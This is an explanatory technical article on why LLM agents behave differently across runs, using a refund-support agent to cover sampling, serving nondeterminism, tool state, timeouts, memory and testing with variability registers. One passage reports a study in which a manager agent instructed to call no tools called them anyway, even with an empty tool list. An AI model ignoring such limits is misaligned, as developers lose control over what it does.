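# Known unknowns in AI agents: listing expected sources of variable behaviour and testing whether different routes reach the same goal

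## What is a known unknown in an agent's behaviour?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a database search, and software carries it out. The model then reads the result and chooses again, until the agent stops. Language models usually generate text by a partly random procedure, and the databases and services they use change over time. An agent given the same task twice may therefore take different actions, and sometimes reach a different result.

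Developers can foresee much of the variation in an agent's behaviour. A known unknown is a source of variation that they have identified but whose value or effect they cannot predict in a given run. For example, they know that a database will sometimes respond too slowly, but not whether it will do so on the next request.

### The agent loop

Suppose a customer-support agent has four tools. It can look up an order, read the refund policy, issue a refund, and escalate the case to a person. A customer writes that the kettle in order A173 arrived cracked and that she wants her money back.

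*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial built around much the same agent, describes each round of the loop as the chain S → Y → A → O → S′. At the start of the round, the state S consists of the customer's goal, the conversation so far, any retrieved text, the available tools, and the condition of the outside world (the order database, the clock, the support queue). The software passes some of this to the model, which generates an output Y. The software then parses Y into an action A, such as a call to look up order A173. The tool returns an observation O, which depends on both the call and what the database holds at that moment. All of this goes into a new state S′, from which the next round starts.

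In a simple run, the agent looks up the order in the first round and finds that it cost £40 and arrived twelve days ago. In the second, it looks up the policy, which allows refunds on damaged goods for thirty days. In the third, it issues the refund, and then it writes to the customer and stops. The trajectory is the full record of the run, including every model output, tool call, tool result and the final answer. The route is only the order and kind of the actions, ignoring differences in wording.

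The first round could easily have gone differently. Hydari and Iqbal give invented probabilities for their agent's first action: 63.7% for looking up the order, 20.2% for escalating, 14.2% for asking a clarifying question and 1.9% for denying the request. With those probabilities, two independent runs would start with the same action only about 47% of the time. Different first actions return different observations, so the runs begin the second round in different states and can diverge further.

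### Known knowns, known unknowns, unknown unknowns

The phrase "known unknowns" became famous in February 2002, when a journalist at a Pentagon briefing told Donald Rumsfeld, the US Secretary of Defense, that reports suggested no direct link between Saddam Hussein and terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld replied that there are things we know we know, things we know we do not know, and "the ones we don't know we don't know". In his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, he wrote that he first heard a variant of the phrase in the late 1990s from William Graham, a former NASA administrator.

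Engineers were using the distinction decades earlier to argue about money. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the official history of the US Defense Secretary's department, traces one version to a 1968 study for the Aerospace Industries Association. Hudson Drake of North American Rockwell, a participant in the study, argued that a contractor is aware of some technical unknowns and can estimate their costs quite precisely, but cannot estimate at all the costs of others, which he called "unanticipated unknowns". One example was the C-5A transport aircraft, which needed beryllium brakes after standard carbon or alloy steel brakes proved inadequate. In the same year, Lt. Gen. William B. Bunker used the terms "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" to sort the technical problems of complex weapons. Lighter (2011), in *unknown unknowns*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list,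 found "unknown unknowns" in a 1969 Senate hearing on defence spending and noted that people were already shortening it to "unk-unk".

Drake's use is closer to an agent developer's problem than Rumsfeld's. A contractor can budget for an unknown he has named, and a developer can likewise write a test for one and set a limit on it.

For the refund agent, one known known is that the refund tool rejects any sum above the price of the order, because a line of code enforces this limit. A known unknown is whether the next run will open with a lookup or an escalation. Developers can give an example of an unknown unknown only in hindsight. For instance, the warehouse might begin to mark exchanged orders as "cancelled", leading the agent to refund customers who already have a replacement. No developer would have thought of order labels as a source of variation until someone noticed the first such refund,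 but the warehouse staff would have known about the labels. David Barnhart made this point in the exchange that Lighter was answering, noting that one group may know what another does not.

*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022), which opens with Rumsfeld's words, explains why some unknown unknowns always remain. Many AI systems work in environments that nobody can fully specify and that drift towards conditions the designers never considered.

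Repeated runs can turn an unexpected behaviour into a known unknown. In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David (2025) ran a small calculator application 290 times on a single formula, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5. A manager agent had instructions to delegate the arithmetic and call no tools itself, but in most runs it called the arithmetic tools. Some runs also used the tool for evaluating parentheses, although the formula has none, because the model had added brackets. The paper separates decision points, where the developer's instructions call for a branch, from variation points, where the model's inconsistency causes one. Once the logs had revealed the manager's tool calls, these were a known unknown, and Fournier and colleagues proposed to prevent them by giving the manager an explicitly empty list of tools.

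### Source, appearance and consequence

People who say that an agent "behaved differently" may mean any of three things, which Hydari and Iqbal distinguish as sources, manifestations and consequences. The source is where the variation enters, the manifestation is how it appears in the trajectory, and the consequence is its effect on the customer or the business.

| Source | Appearance in the trajectory | Consequence for the customer |
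|---|---|---|
| The model samples a different word | The agent escalates instead of looking up the order | She waits for a person |
| The model samples a different word | The closing message has other phrasing | None |
| Staff shorten the refund window overnight | The same policy call returns "7 days" | The agent refuses a claim it would have paid yesterday |
| The refund service pays, then times out | The agent calls the refund tool again | She receives £80 |

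The first two rows have the same source, and only one of them matters. The mapping is loose in the other direction as well: a second refund call might follow a timeout, or the model might simply have generated the call twice. This is why the confusion is costly in practice. Logs record appearances and complaints record consequences, but a fix has to act on the source. A developer who responds to the double refund by making the model's sampling less random has treated the wrong row. (The sources enter at several layers, from the model's sampling to the tools and the live data.)

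### When the route changes the outcome

In one run on order A173, the agent looks up the order, reads the policy and refunds £40. In another, it reads the policy before looking up the order, then refunds £40. The routes differ, but both lead to the same end state, with one refund and one closed case. This is route variation, and it makes no difference to the customer.

Now suppose the shop also wants its staff to know about every cracked kettle, so the agent has to both refund the customer and escalate the case, and escalating locks the order until someone has reviewed it. If the agent refunds first, the customer gets her money and the staff get their report. If it escalates first, the refund tool rejects the call because the order is locked, and the customer has to wait for her money until someone reviews the case. Both runs make the same two calls with the same arguments, but the outcome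 depends on which call comes first, which is an example of path dependence.

The agent can read the policy and look up the order in either sequence, because neither action changes anything in the outside world. Refunding and escalating both write to the database, so the second call runs on data that the first has changed.

Path dependence can also arise through the model's context, even when the agent writes nothing to a database. In *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026), researchers gave two models tasks whose final information was equivalent but arrived in a different order. Both models succeeded less often when an ambiguous version of the task came first and the clarification followed. The proposed explanation is that the model sticks with its early interpretation. The researchers treat the ordering result as preliminary evidence because it overlaps with recency bias, the tendency to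 give extra weight to the latest information. If the effect holds for the refund agent, a customer who opens with "my order is wrong" and mentions the crack later could get a worse result than one who says both at once.

How much an agent's route contributes to its failures is still an open question. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports 515 model-task pairs in which some runs succeeded and others failed. Because the model and task are the same within each pair, neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain the difference. The proposed explanation is that successful runs tend to share a characteristic set of tools, and that departing from this set causes failure.

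Two runs can differ in route and outcome without the difference in route causing the difference in outcome. Someone may have edited the policy between the runs, or the last step may have varied by chance. One way to check for chance is to hold the history fixed and repeat only the last step. *Divergent Paths* (2026) did this with runs in which a model plays a doctor and finishes with a diagnosis. Each run was rebuilt up to the final turn, which was then sampled ten times. Across three versions of the agent, only 40–61% of runs received the same grade on all ten samples. In 17–34% of runs, the same history led to a correct diagnosis in three to seven of the ten samples and a wrong one in the rest.

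The refund agent is less exposed to this, at least where money is concerned. *Divergent Paths* finds no similar effect in Tau2-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, because the state of the environment determines the score there. The agent's closing message can misreport a payment that is already in the ledger, but it can't undo the payment.

### What more knowledge would remove

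Rumsfeld's example of a known unknown was the extent of Iran's nuclear programme, and he noted that asking the right questions might turn it into a known known. Only some of the refund agent's known unknowns could become known in this way.

Zhang, Yue and He (2026), in *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in a study of a system that interprets heart ultrasounds. Epistemological uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and better data, models or reasoning can in principle reduce it. Ontological uncertainty is inherent in the system or its surroundings and would remain even with complete information.

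A single entry on the developer's list can contain both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the agent opens with an escalation in 20% of runs, but the developer doesn't yet know this rate. An estimate from 100 runs has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and one from 10,000 runs has a standard error of 0.4 points. More runs reduce the uncertainty about the rate, but the next run still has a 20% chance of opening with an escalation, however well the developer knows the rate. Calling something a "known unknown" means only that developers are aware of a gap, whether or not they can close it.

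Time can also turn one kind of unknown into the other, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Whether the customer will answer a clarifying question is undecided today, but by tomorrow she will have either answered or not. If the log doesn't include her answer, the developer just lacks information about something that has already happened.

The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is debatable. Zhang and colleagues class divergent reasoning on identical inputs as reducible, which looks odd for something random. Hydari and Iqbal give a reason to accept this classification. A model's output repeats exactly if its weights, context, sampling procedure, numerical environment and pseudo-random number generator state are all fixed. On that view, sampling is never irreducible. However, a developer who rents a model through a commercial service controls few of those conditions. *Divergent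 Paths* uses "irreducible" more narrowly, for the chance that remains after reading the whole trajectory up to the last step. That remaining chance limits how well any predictor reading the trajectory can separate successes from failures, with a ceiling of 0.89–0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

For someone running a refund agent, the useful question is what would still vary after the developer has taken every measure they can. The terms "reducible" and "irreducible" are plainer than "ontological", and safer because Rueß and Burton use "ontological" for gaps in a specification that arise from conditions nobody considered, which are closer to unknown unknowns.

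### Why an exact-output test does not fit

Programmers commonly test software by storing the expected answer and failing any version that returns something else. This works because a conventional function gives the same result for the same input. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) calls such tests "flaky by design" when they are applied to an agent, meaning that they can pass and fail with no change to the code. False failures become more likely as tests are added. If a good agent reproduced each stored answer 80% of the time, it would pass all of twenty independent tests about once in ninety attempts.

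The test can also pass runs that should fail, because "Your refund is on its way" matches the stored answer whether the agent paid £40, £80 or nothing. Comparing routes instead of answers can lead to the same two kinds of error. An exact match on the route would fail one of the two harmless runs on order A173. A looser rule that checked only which tools the agent called would pass both runs on the locked order, including the one that left the customer without a refund.

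Developers can try to remove the variation instead. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* pairs 19 tasks with ten simulated tools that always return the same result, so that any remaining difference comes from the model. Hydari and Iqbal also recommend frozen environments and fixed random seeds for diagnosis, but warn that neither makes the deployed agent deterministic. Customers will use the agent with a live database. Variation is also worth measuring because it can show how uncertain the agent is. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) uses agreement across repeated runs as a signal of that uncertainty, which a single comparison with a stored answer can't provide.

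The developer needs to list the expected sources of variation, test whether different routes reach the same goal, and monitor the agent once customers are using it. No single standard appears to cover all three, and developers borrow from software testing, statistics and government guidance.

The list is called a variability register, and it records the expected effect, control, test and live signal for each known unknown. For the refund timeout, the expected effect might be the risk of a second payment, the control a refund tool that accepts one refund per order, the test a simulated timeout after payment, and the live signal a count of repeated refund calls. Developers test many runs of the same task with a goal check instead of a stored answer. A goal check is a rule that decides from the end state, and where necessary from the trajectory, whether a run met its goal acceptably. Monitoring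 compares live behaviour with a baseline, which is the spread of some measure over runs of an accepted version, and triggers action when the measure passes a limit that the developer fixed beforehand. Sometimes the measure passes the limit and no entry in the register explains why. In the case of the relabelled orders, a rise in refunds on "cancelled" items might be the first sign of the warehouse's new practice.

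## Where does the variation come from?

Every source of variation enters the agent's loop at a specific point. The table traces the cracked kettle example through two rounds of the loop in Hydari and Iqbal's notation, with the state S split into G, C, M, Tools and the environment E.

| Symbol | Meaning | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | The customer's goal | Money back for the kettle | Unchanged |
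| C | Conversation so far | Her message | Her message, the lookup and its result |
| M | Memory and retrieved text | Empty | Empty |
| Tools | Tools the agent may call | Look up, read policy, refund, escalate | Unchanged |
| E | Condition of the outside world | A173 delivered, not refunded | Unchanged, unless someone has edited it |
| Y | Tokens the model generates | Text of a lookup call | Text of a policy call |
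| A | Action parsed from Y | Look up A173 | Read the refund policy |
| O | Observation returned | "£40, arrived 12 days ago" | "Damaged goods: 30 days" |

Four equations describe a round:

Y = D(P(· | S), R)

A = Parse(Y)

O = Respond(A, E)

S′ = Update(S, Y, A, O)

P(· | S) is the probability the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of one) in state S. The decoder D uses these probabilities to choose a token, with a pseudo-random number generator whose current state is R. Parse and Update are ordinary software, and Respond stands for whatever carries out the action, such as the order database or the refund service.

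If two runs differ in round 1, something on the right-hand side of these equations must have differed. The environment needs particular care because it also changes without the agent doing anything. If staff shorten the refund window between the two rounds, the new window is part of the state in round 2, even though nothing in round 1 caused it.

### Token sampling

For each token it generates, the model computes a raw score z for every entry in its vocabulary. The softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities:

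pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Suppose the refund agent has three candidate first actions, each a single token, with scores taken from Hydari and Iqbal's example.

| First action | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 64.9% | 87.0% |
| Escalate | 1.35 | 20.6% | 8.7% |
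| Ask a question | 1.0 | 14.5% | 4.3% |

At T = 1 the three exponentials are 12.18, 3.86 and 2.72, which add up to 18.76, so the lookup's probability is 12.18 / 18.76, or 64.9%. Halving the temperature squares each exponential, so the lookup's advantage over escalation grows from about 3:1 to about 10:1. The chance that two independent runs open with the same action rises from 49% to 77%.

The decoder chooses by laying the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and drawing a random number in that range. At T = 1 the lookup's share ends at 0.649, so a draw of 0.70 selects escalation, but at T = 0.5 the same draw selects the lookup. Fixing the random numbers can therefore still produce different choices if the probabilities change. Many decoders also remove unlikely tokens before drawing. With "top-p" set to 0.8, the decoder keeps the smallest set of most likely candidates whose combined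 probability is at least 80%. At T = 1 this removes the clarifying question and leaves a 76% chance of a lookup and a 24% chance of escalation.

In principle, a developer can replay this layer exactly by fixing the generator state and every other input to the model call. Hydari and Iqbal note that some commercial services accept a seed but promise only their best effort at repeating an output. Others have removed the sampling controls. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k (a cut-off at a fixed number of candidates). OpenRouter says the same of Claude Sonnet 5 and adds that requests containing these settings still succeed, so a developer who asks Sonnet 5 for temperature 0 gets no warning that the setting had no effect.

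### Serving, and why temperature 0 is not enough

At temperature 0, most decoders take the highest-scoring token, so random numbers no longer affect the choice. The same input should therefore produce the same output, but it often doesn't.

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store the model's numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers for 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time and ends with 100. If it adds in pairs, it gets 100 (rounded from 100.4) and 0.8, which add up to 100.8 and round to 101.

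The order of addition changes because servers process several customers' requests together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a processor that has two units. If the batch holds one request, the processor splits its sum between the units to keep both busy, and so adds in pairs. If the batch holds four, each unit computes whole sums from left to right. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how many other requests are in its batch.

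Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues against the explanation many engineers had given, that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. Repeating one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics processor gives identical bits every time, and the operations in a model's normal forward computation behave the same way. The server's output is a fixed function of all the requests it is handling, but each customer sees only her own, so the output can seem random to her.

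Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 started to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers switched to batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the deterministic version took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26.

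Two popular open-source serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, now offer this as a setting. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's mode, which builds on the Thinking Machines work. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still labels the feature as beta.

Deterministic inference can reduce throughput. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran eleven requests together and measured 931 tokens per second in the ordinary mode. When one request needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use slower routines, and speed fell to 415 tokens per second. They suspect that this slowdown is why operators mostly keep deterministic inference for debugging and verification. Their own system generates at full speed, then recomputes recent tokens in fixed-size blocks and rolls back wherever the results differ. Zhao and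 colleagues pad every generation batch to the same size and process each new prompt alone, which gave 15–324% more throughput than batch-invariant routines.

The deterministic modes also have gaps. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared raw scores bit by bit while changing the batch, how the prompt was split into chunks, whether tokens were processed all at once or one at a time, and whether stored work was reused. On Llama 3.1 8B, scores in vLLM's deterministic mode matched in every comparison. SGLang's did too with one of its two attention routines, but with the other they matched in only 3 of the 384 comparisons between processing tokens all at once and one at a time. On Gemma 3 4B, every deterministic configuration of both programs had mismatches in all four categories. vLLM's list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3, so developers should check the list before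 relying on the setting. Qin and colleagues add that a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug, and that most tiny changes in score don't change the chosen token.

Reusing stored work matters especially for agents because each round sends the model a longer version of the same conversation. The server may have kept its computation from earlier rounds or discarded it to free memory, so scores in round 5 can depend on how busy the server was in round 4.

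A developer who runs the model in-house can pin the weights, hardware and software versions, switch on the deterministic mode, and test that mode on the exact setup. Zhao and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't extend to other hardware, kernel versions or number formats. A developer who uses the model through a provider can record little more than the version name.

### What reaches the model

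The model receives only part of the state. Software selects that part and assembles it into a context, the text that the model processes. Two runs with the same customer message can start from different contexts, in which case the developer hasn't repeated the same model call.

Suppose the refund agent doesn't call a policy tool but retrieves the three passages that best match the customer's message, and the clause on damaged goods ranks third. If someone then publishes a page about descaling kettles that matches slightly better, the clause drops to fourth. The agent now decides the case without it, although nobody has changed the policy, the prompt or the model. Long conversations create a similar risk if the software drops the oldest messages to save space, because one of them may mention the crack.

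Most of this is easy to keep fixed, because the developer controls the software that assembles the context. Hydari and Iqbal recommend freezing or replaying the constructed context, the retrieval results, the memory, the tool list and the policies. The log has to contain the context exactly as the software sent it, because nobody can reliably reconstruct last week's context from last week's message once the search index has changed.

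### Parsing, retries and timeouts

The software between the model and its tools can handle identical text in different ways. Suppose the model writes a refund call with "£40" in a field that should hold a number. A lenient parser strips the pound sign and the refund goes through, while a strict one rejects the call, adds an error message to the context and prompts the model to try again. The retry samples new text from the model, and after two failures a fallback rule might pass the case to a person. Updating a parsing library can therefore change how often customers have to wait for staff.

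Timeouts make the path depend on speed as well. If the software waits five seconds for a reply, the agent gets an order record when the database answers in 4.9 seconds and an error when it answers in 5.1, even though the data are the same.

Developers can fix the parser version, the validation rules and the number of retries. Timing is harder to control in live use, but a test can replace real delays with scripted ones so that the lookup times out on the second call of every run.

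### Tool state

A tool's result O depends on the call A and the environment E, written O = Respond(A, E). Tool state is the part of the environment that matters to a given call. It produces variation that does not come from the model, and Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that introspection on the model cannot estimate it. Even if the refund agent is completely certain that it should look up order A173, the lookup could return something new.

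Live data are an obvious source of variation because they can change while the agent is working. The agent reads in round 1 that nobody has refunded the kettle, but a member of staff refunds the customer by phone before the agent acts in round 3. The agent reasoned correctly from a record that is now out of date. Reading the order again just before paying reduces the risk, but someone could still issue a refund between the check and the payment. Only the refund service can prevent this, by checking the order and making the payment as a single operation.

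An agent's timing can change the result near a deadline or a change of date. If a customer requests a refund at 23:58 on the last day of the refund window and the agent reads the policy at 23:59, its refund call might arrive at 00:01 and be refused, whereas a faster run would have issued the refund. If the shop works on British Summer Time and its database on Coordinated Universal Time, their dates will also differ for an hour every night. Tests can avoid both problems if the tools take the time from a clock that the developer sets.

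Rate limits can make the result of one run depend on other runs. Suppose a tool accepts 60 calls a minute, and a developer starts twenty test runs at once, each making four calls within the minute. The tool rejects 20 of the 80 calls, so some runs fail because of the others. A developer who treats the twenty results as independent will misjudge the agent's reliability.

Permissions can change the result of a tool call or remove a tool from the agent's list. If a login expires after an hour, a short run finishes but a long one stops partway through. If a manager lowers the agent's spending limit to £30, a £40 refund that succeeded on Monday returns an error on Tuesday.

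Caches, which store recent answers to save time, can return information from before the agent's own action. If the lookup tool keeps each answer for five minutes, an agent that checks the order, refunds the kettle and checks again within that time will see no refund and may well issue a second one.

An agent's writes change the state of its tools, so earlier runs can affect later ones even when every tool works perfectly. If a developer runs the kettle task twenty times on one test database, the first run refunds £40 and the other nineteen find an order that already has its refund. The developer has then tested two different tasks, which makes the results look inconsistent. Each run needs a fresh copy of the database.

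Hydari and Iqbal suggest snapshots, mock tools, recorded outputs and replay environments for this layer, but these are not interchangeable. A recording contains responses only to the calls the agent made in the original run. If the agent now asks a clarifying question where it previously looked up the order, the recording has no response to return. A mock tool that always returns the same order record can handle any number of lookups, but it still shows the order as unpaid after the agent has paid. To test an agent that changes data, the developer needs an environment that keeps track of the changes, such as a resettable copy of the database with working versions of the tools.

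### A refund that times out

In round 3 the agent calls the refund tool for £40. The service pays the customer, but its reply gets lost, and after five seconds the software reports a timeout. The agent's context contains only the word "timeout", just as it would if the request had never reached the service. No model, however capable, can tell from that context alone which happened, and each response is wrong in one of the two cases.

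| Agent's response | The service had already paid | The request never arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the refund tool again | She receives £80 | She receives £40 |
| Tells her the refund is done and stops | She receives £40 | She receives nothing |

The rule that rejects any sum above the price of the order doesn't prevent repeat payments, because each £40 payment passes it. The service can also make more payments than there are calls in the trajectory, because many software libraries automatically retry failed requests. If the library tries each call up to three times and the model makes the call twice, the service may receive six requests and pay £240, while the log of the agent's actions shows only two calls.

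Lowering the temperature can make an agent more consistent but also increase its errors. Suppose that 5 in 1,000 refunds time out after the payment has gone through, and that the model retries in 80% of those cases. This produces 4 double payments per 1,000 refunds. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable action, which here is to retry, so double payments rise to 5 per 1,000.

Checking the order before retrying is better, but the agent can still issue a second refund if the answer is cached or the payment takes a minute to appear in the ledger. Making repeated requests harmless is more dependable. The software attaches an identifier, often called an idempotency key, to the intended refund, and the service stores it with the payment. If another request has the same identifier, the service returns the original result without paying again. The agent can then retry safely in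 both columns of the table.

The surrounding software must supply the identifier and keep it the same across retries. If the model generates it as part of the call, it may well generate a new one on the retry. Limiting each order to one refund would also stop the double payment, but it would block a legitimate claim for a second broken item in the same parcel.

Tests should include timeouts both before and after payment. An agent that never retries will pass every test in which the service has already paid, but it will leave some real customers unpaid.

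### Ambiguous requests and user replies

The model has to infer the customer's goal G from her words. "The kettle is cracked, please sort it out" could be a request for a refund or for a new kettle. If the model gives the two readings similar probabilities, some runs will refund her and others will order a replacement. At temperature 0, nearly every run would use the same reading, but it might not be the one she meant.

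When the agent asks a clarifying question, the variation then comes from the customer, who is part of the agent's environment. She may answer at once, answer a different question, or come back after the refund window has closed. *Clarification Is Not Correction* suggested that the order in which she gives her information may also matter.

For testing, a developer can write the customer's replies in advance, but these soon stop making sense because the agent may ask something the script doesn't cover. Using a second language model to play the customer solves this, but its replies are also sampled, so a run can fail because of the simulated customer. Scripted replies work well for comparing two versions of an agent, while a simulated customer is better for finding out what else might happen.

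### Why some differences grow and others die out

An agent runs one loop inside another. The inner loop, a single model call, adds each token to the context for the next token. The outer loop adds each call's output and tool results to the context for the next call. A difference anywhere in the first round can therefore affect everything after it.

Gond and colleagues measured the inner loop by running 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then again alongside other traffic. A typical pair of answers matched for hundreds of tokens, because the rounding differences rarely changed which token the decoder chose. After the first changed token, the answers usually stopped matching almost immediately. Comparing exact tokens overstates the practical effect, because one extra word can make a sentence register as different from that point on even if its meaning is the same.

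For an agent, much of this divergence disappears at the Parse step. The model may introduce its call with "Let me check that order" or "I'll look this up first", but the software extracts the same lookup of A173 from both, and the database returns the same record. The difference in wording has had no effect outside the conversation, though it remains in the history, where it might still influence a later choice.

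A difference in the action can also have no effect on the rest of the run, depending on the data. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query for customers whose status is "active" and another for those whose status is "active" or "pending". If no customers are pending today, both queries return the same list and the runs continue in the same way. The runs would diverge tomorrow if three customers were pending, but a test on today's data would not show the difference.

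Differences tend to grow when an action changes the environment or closes off later options, as when an escalation locks the order before the agent can issue the refund. They are also likely to grow when the agent writes down a wrong conclusion, because the mistake stays in its context and looks like an established fact. An agent that has misread A173 as A137 will look up the wrong order, read the policy for the wrong product, and give an explanation for its refusal that is consistent with those errors.

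Because steps within a run depend on each other, an agent's success rate per step is a poor guide to how often whole runs succeed. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and errors are independent, it completes ten steps without an error in 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of runs. If it instead gets every step wrong in one run out of twenty and makes no errors in the rest, its success rate per step is still 95%, but it completes 95% of runs without an error. Lin and colleagues found that errors at different steps do cluster within runs, in experiments with four models and up to 50 steps.

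### Several agents and lasting memory

When several agents share a task, one agent's output becomes part of the next agent's state. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes an agent that extracts the wrong user ID from a conversation and passes it to a second agent, which accepts it as valid and retrieves the wrong person's account. The paper does not measure how often such failures happen, but its argument is plausible because the second agent usually doesn't have the conversation that would reveal the mistake. In Fournier and colleagues' calculator, the manager did work it should have delegated, which is some direct evidence that the division of labour can also vary between runs.

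Agents can also interfere with each other without communicating. Suppose the customer complains by chat and by email, and a separate agent handles each message. Both look up A173, both find it unpaid, and both refund £40. Neither agent has made an error. An idempotency key would stop the second payment only if the software derived the key from the order and the damaged item, rather than creating a new one for each conversation.

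Persistent memory, meaning notes that an agent keeps from one run to the next, lets chance variation in one run affect later runs. After the kettle case, the agent might or might not save the note "this customer reports damaged goods", depending on a sampled token. If it does, the note becomes part of the starting state of every later run with that customer, and makes escalation more likely when she files her next claim months later.

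When an agent has memory, its first attempt at a task may alter its second. Clearing the memory before each test makes runs comparable, but it only shows how the agent behaves with new customers. To cover returning customers, the developer can save a realistic memory and restore the same copy before every run.

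## How does a developer draw up the list, and what will it miss?

To draw up the list, a developer traces each of the agent's decisions back to its inputs and marks the inputs that can change between runs. The developer then runs the same task repeatedly to find differences that the trace didn't predict, and changes one factor at a time to see which sources matter. The results go into the variability register.

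### Tracing a decision back to its inputs

In round 3 the refund agent decides to pay £40. The model's context for that decision contains the shop's instructions, the customer's message, the order record, the policy text and the descriptions of the four tools. The developer lists these and traces each one to its source. The policy text comes from a page that the customer-service manager can edit. The order record comes from a database that the warehouse, the payment service and the telephone staff all update. The developer also lists the model's version and sampling settings, because they affect the decision even when the context stays the same.

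The developer notes next to each input who or what can change it, and how often. The tool descriptions might change only with a new release of the agent, the policy twice a year, the order records every minute, and the sampled tokens at every call. The names are as useful as the frequencies because the developer can ask those people about upcoming changes, such as the warehouse's new label.

A trace can easily miss inputs that someone set up long ago. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), which tells researchers what to report about their studies, requires them to describe context files, skills, hooks (small programs that run automatically at set points), settings and rules, because these steer an agent in the same way as its prompt. A developer who logs only the prompt would miss a colleague's edit to any of these. The paper also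 separates the model's reasoning and outputs from its tool calls, and both from its interactions with users, other agents and the environment.

Government guidance can suggest more entries for the list. The Australian Government's addendum on agentic AI to its technical standard requires agencies to evaluate how agents interact with tools, the environment and memory. The criteria for tools include the choice of tool, the accuracy of the parameters, and each tool's cost, latency and ability to recover from faults. One criterion is that the agent's workflow and the software that coordinates it should not duplicate responsibilities. This applies to the refund timeout, because the software library and the model can both retry the same payment.

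The criterion that tools return consistent responses needs some interpretation, because an order lookup should return something new after a refund. A useful register would record which tools can return different responses to the same call, and whether the agent should expect this. The environment criteria cover data sources, infrastructure and governance constraints, which for the shop would include the agent's spending limit. The memory criteria include how long retrieval takes. If the customer's notes arrive too late, the agent may treat her as a new customer.

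The UK's Cross Government Testing Community has a broader framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, which Mibin Boban drafted in 2025. For agents, it recommends simulating changes in the environment and checking that behaviour stays consistent and safe. It also recommends retesting whenever the data, model or surrounding pipeline changes, so each of these deserves at least one entry on the list. The framework is, in its own words, "not a checklist", and a developer would not learn from either document that this particular shop caches its orders for five minutes.

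### Comparing runs, and separating intended from accidental variation

The developer then runs the same task many times and compares the routes to find the first point where they differ. If the trace explains the difference, the developer adds nothing to the register. An unexplained difference, such as the agent reading the policy twice in some runs, is a candidate for a new entry.

Developers intend some splits. Suppose the shop instructs its agent to escalate any claim above £100. A run on a £140 coffee machine should then split from a run on a £40 kettle, and removing that split would break the agent. But if two runs on the same kettle split because one of them escalates, the developer didn't specify that split, and it may need a fix.

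Fournier and colleagues tried to automate this distinction in their calculator application. They turned the 290 runs into a log of timestamped tool calls and used process mining, which reconstructs a flow chart from such logs, to find the points where runs split. For example, after the calculator agent had done the division, either it or the manager did the addition. The researchers wrote this split as a rule in plain English, then asked a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to find an instruction in the application's specification that stated or implied the rule. A match would suggest that the developer intended the split, while the lack of one would suggest that it arose by accident.

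The model found a match in the instruction to multiply first, then divide, then add and finally subtract. It concluded that this implied the rule, which would make the split intentional. But the instruction gives only the order of the operations. The developer had never specified which agent should perform the addition. The researchers spotted this gap themselves. On this evidence, the method is good at finding the relevant instruction, but a person still has to judge whether it covers the whole split.

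The repair also took two attempts. Fournier and colleagues first gave the manager an empty list of tools, but it still called some. They then rewrote the task and the manager's description to forbid tool use more strictly. After that, only the calculator agent called tools. The experiment used a toy application with one formula, and they examined only one split in this way, so they call for trials on real applications. Rare splits are also easy to miss. They calculate that it takes about 300 runs through a split to have a 95% chance of seeing a branch that 1% of runs follow.

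Intended and accidental variation can occur at the same split. If the developer tells the shop's agent to "escalate unusual cases", the model has to judge which cases are unusual, and two runs may treat the same cracked kettle differently. The developer wanted some cases to go to staff, but probably didn't want the selection to be random. A more exact rule, such as escalating a customer's third claim in a year, would still send some cases to staff but remove most of the accidental variation.

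### Changing one factor at a time

Comparing runs shows where they differ but may not show why. To find the cause, the developer changes one factor and holds everything else fixed.

*Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) does this with existing records of coding agents. An agent's behaviour depends on both its model and its framework, the software that runs the loop. Testing every model with each of 43 frameworks would have taken thousands of runs. A public leaderboard already held 64,380 trajectories, but developers had submitted only their best combinations, so a simple comparison would have mixed up the effects of model and framework. The study therefore compared 33 models on one framework to isolate the effect of the model, then followed three models across six to eight frameworks each to isolate that of the framework.

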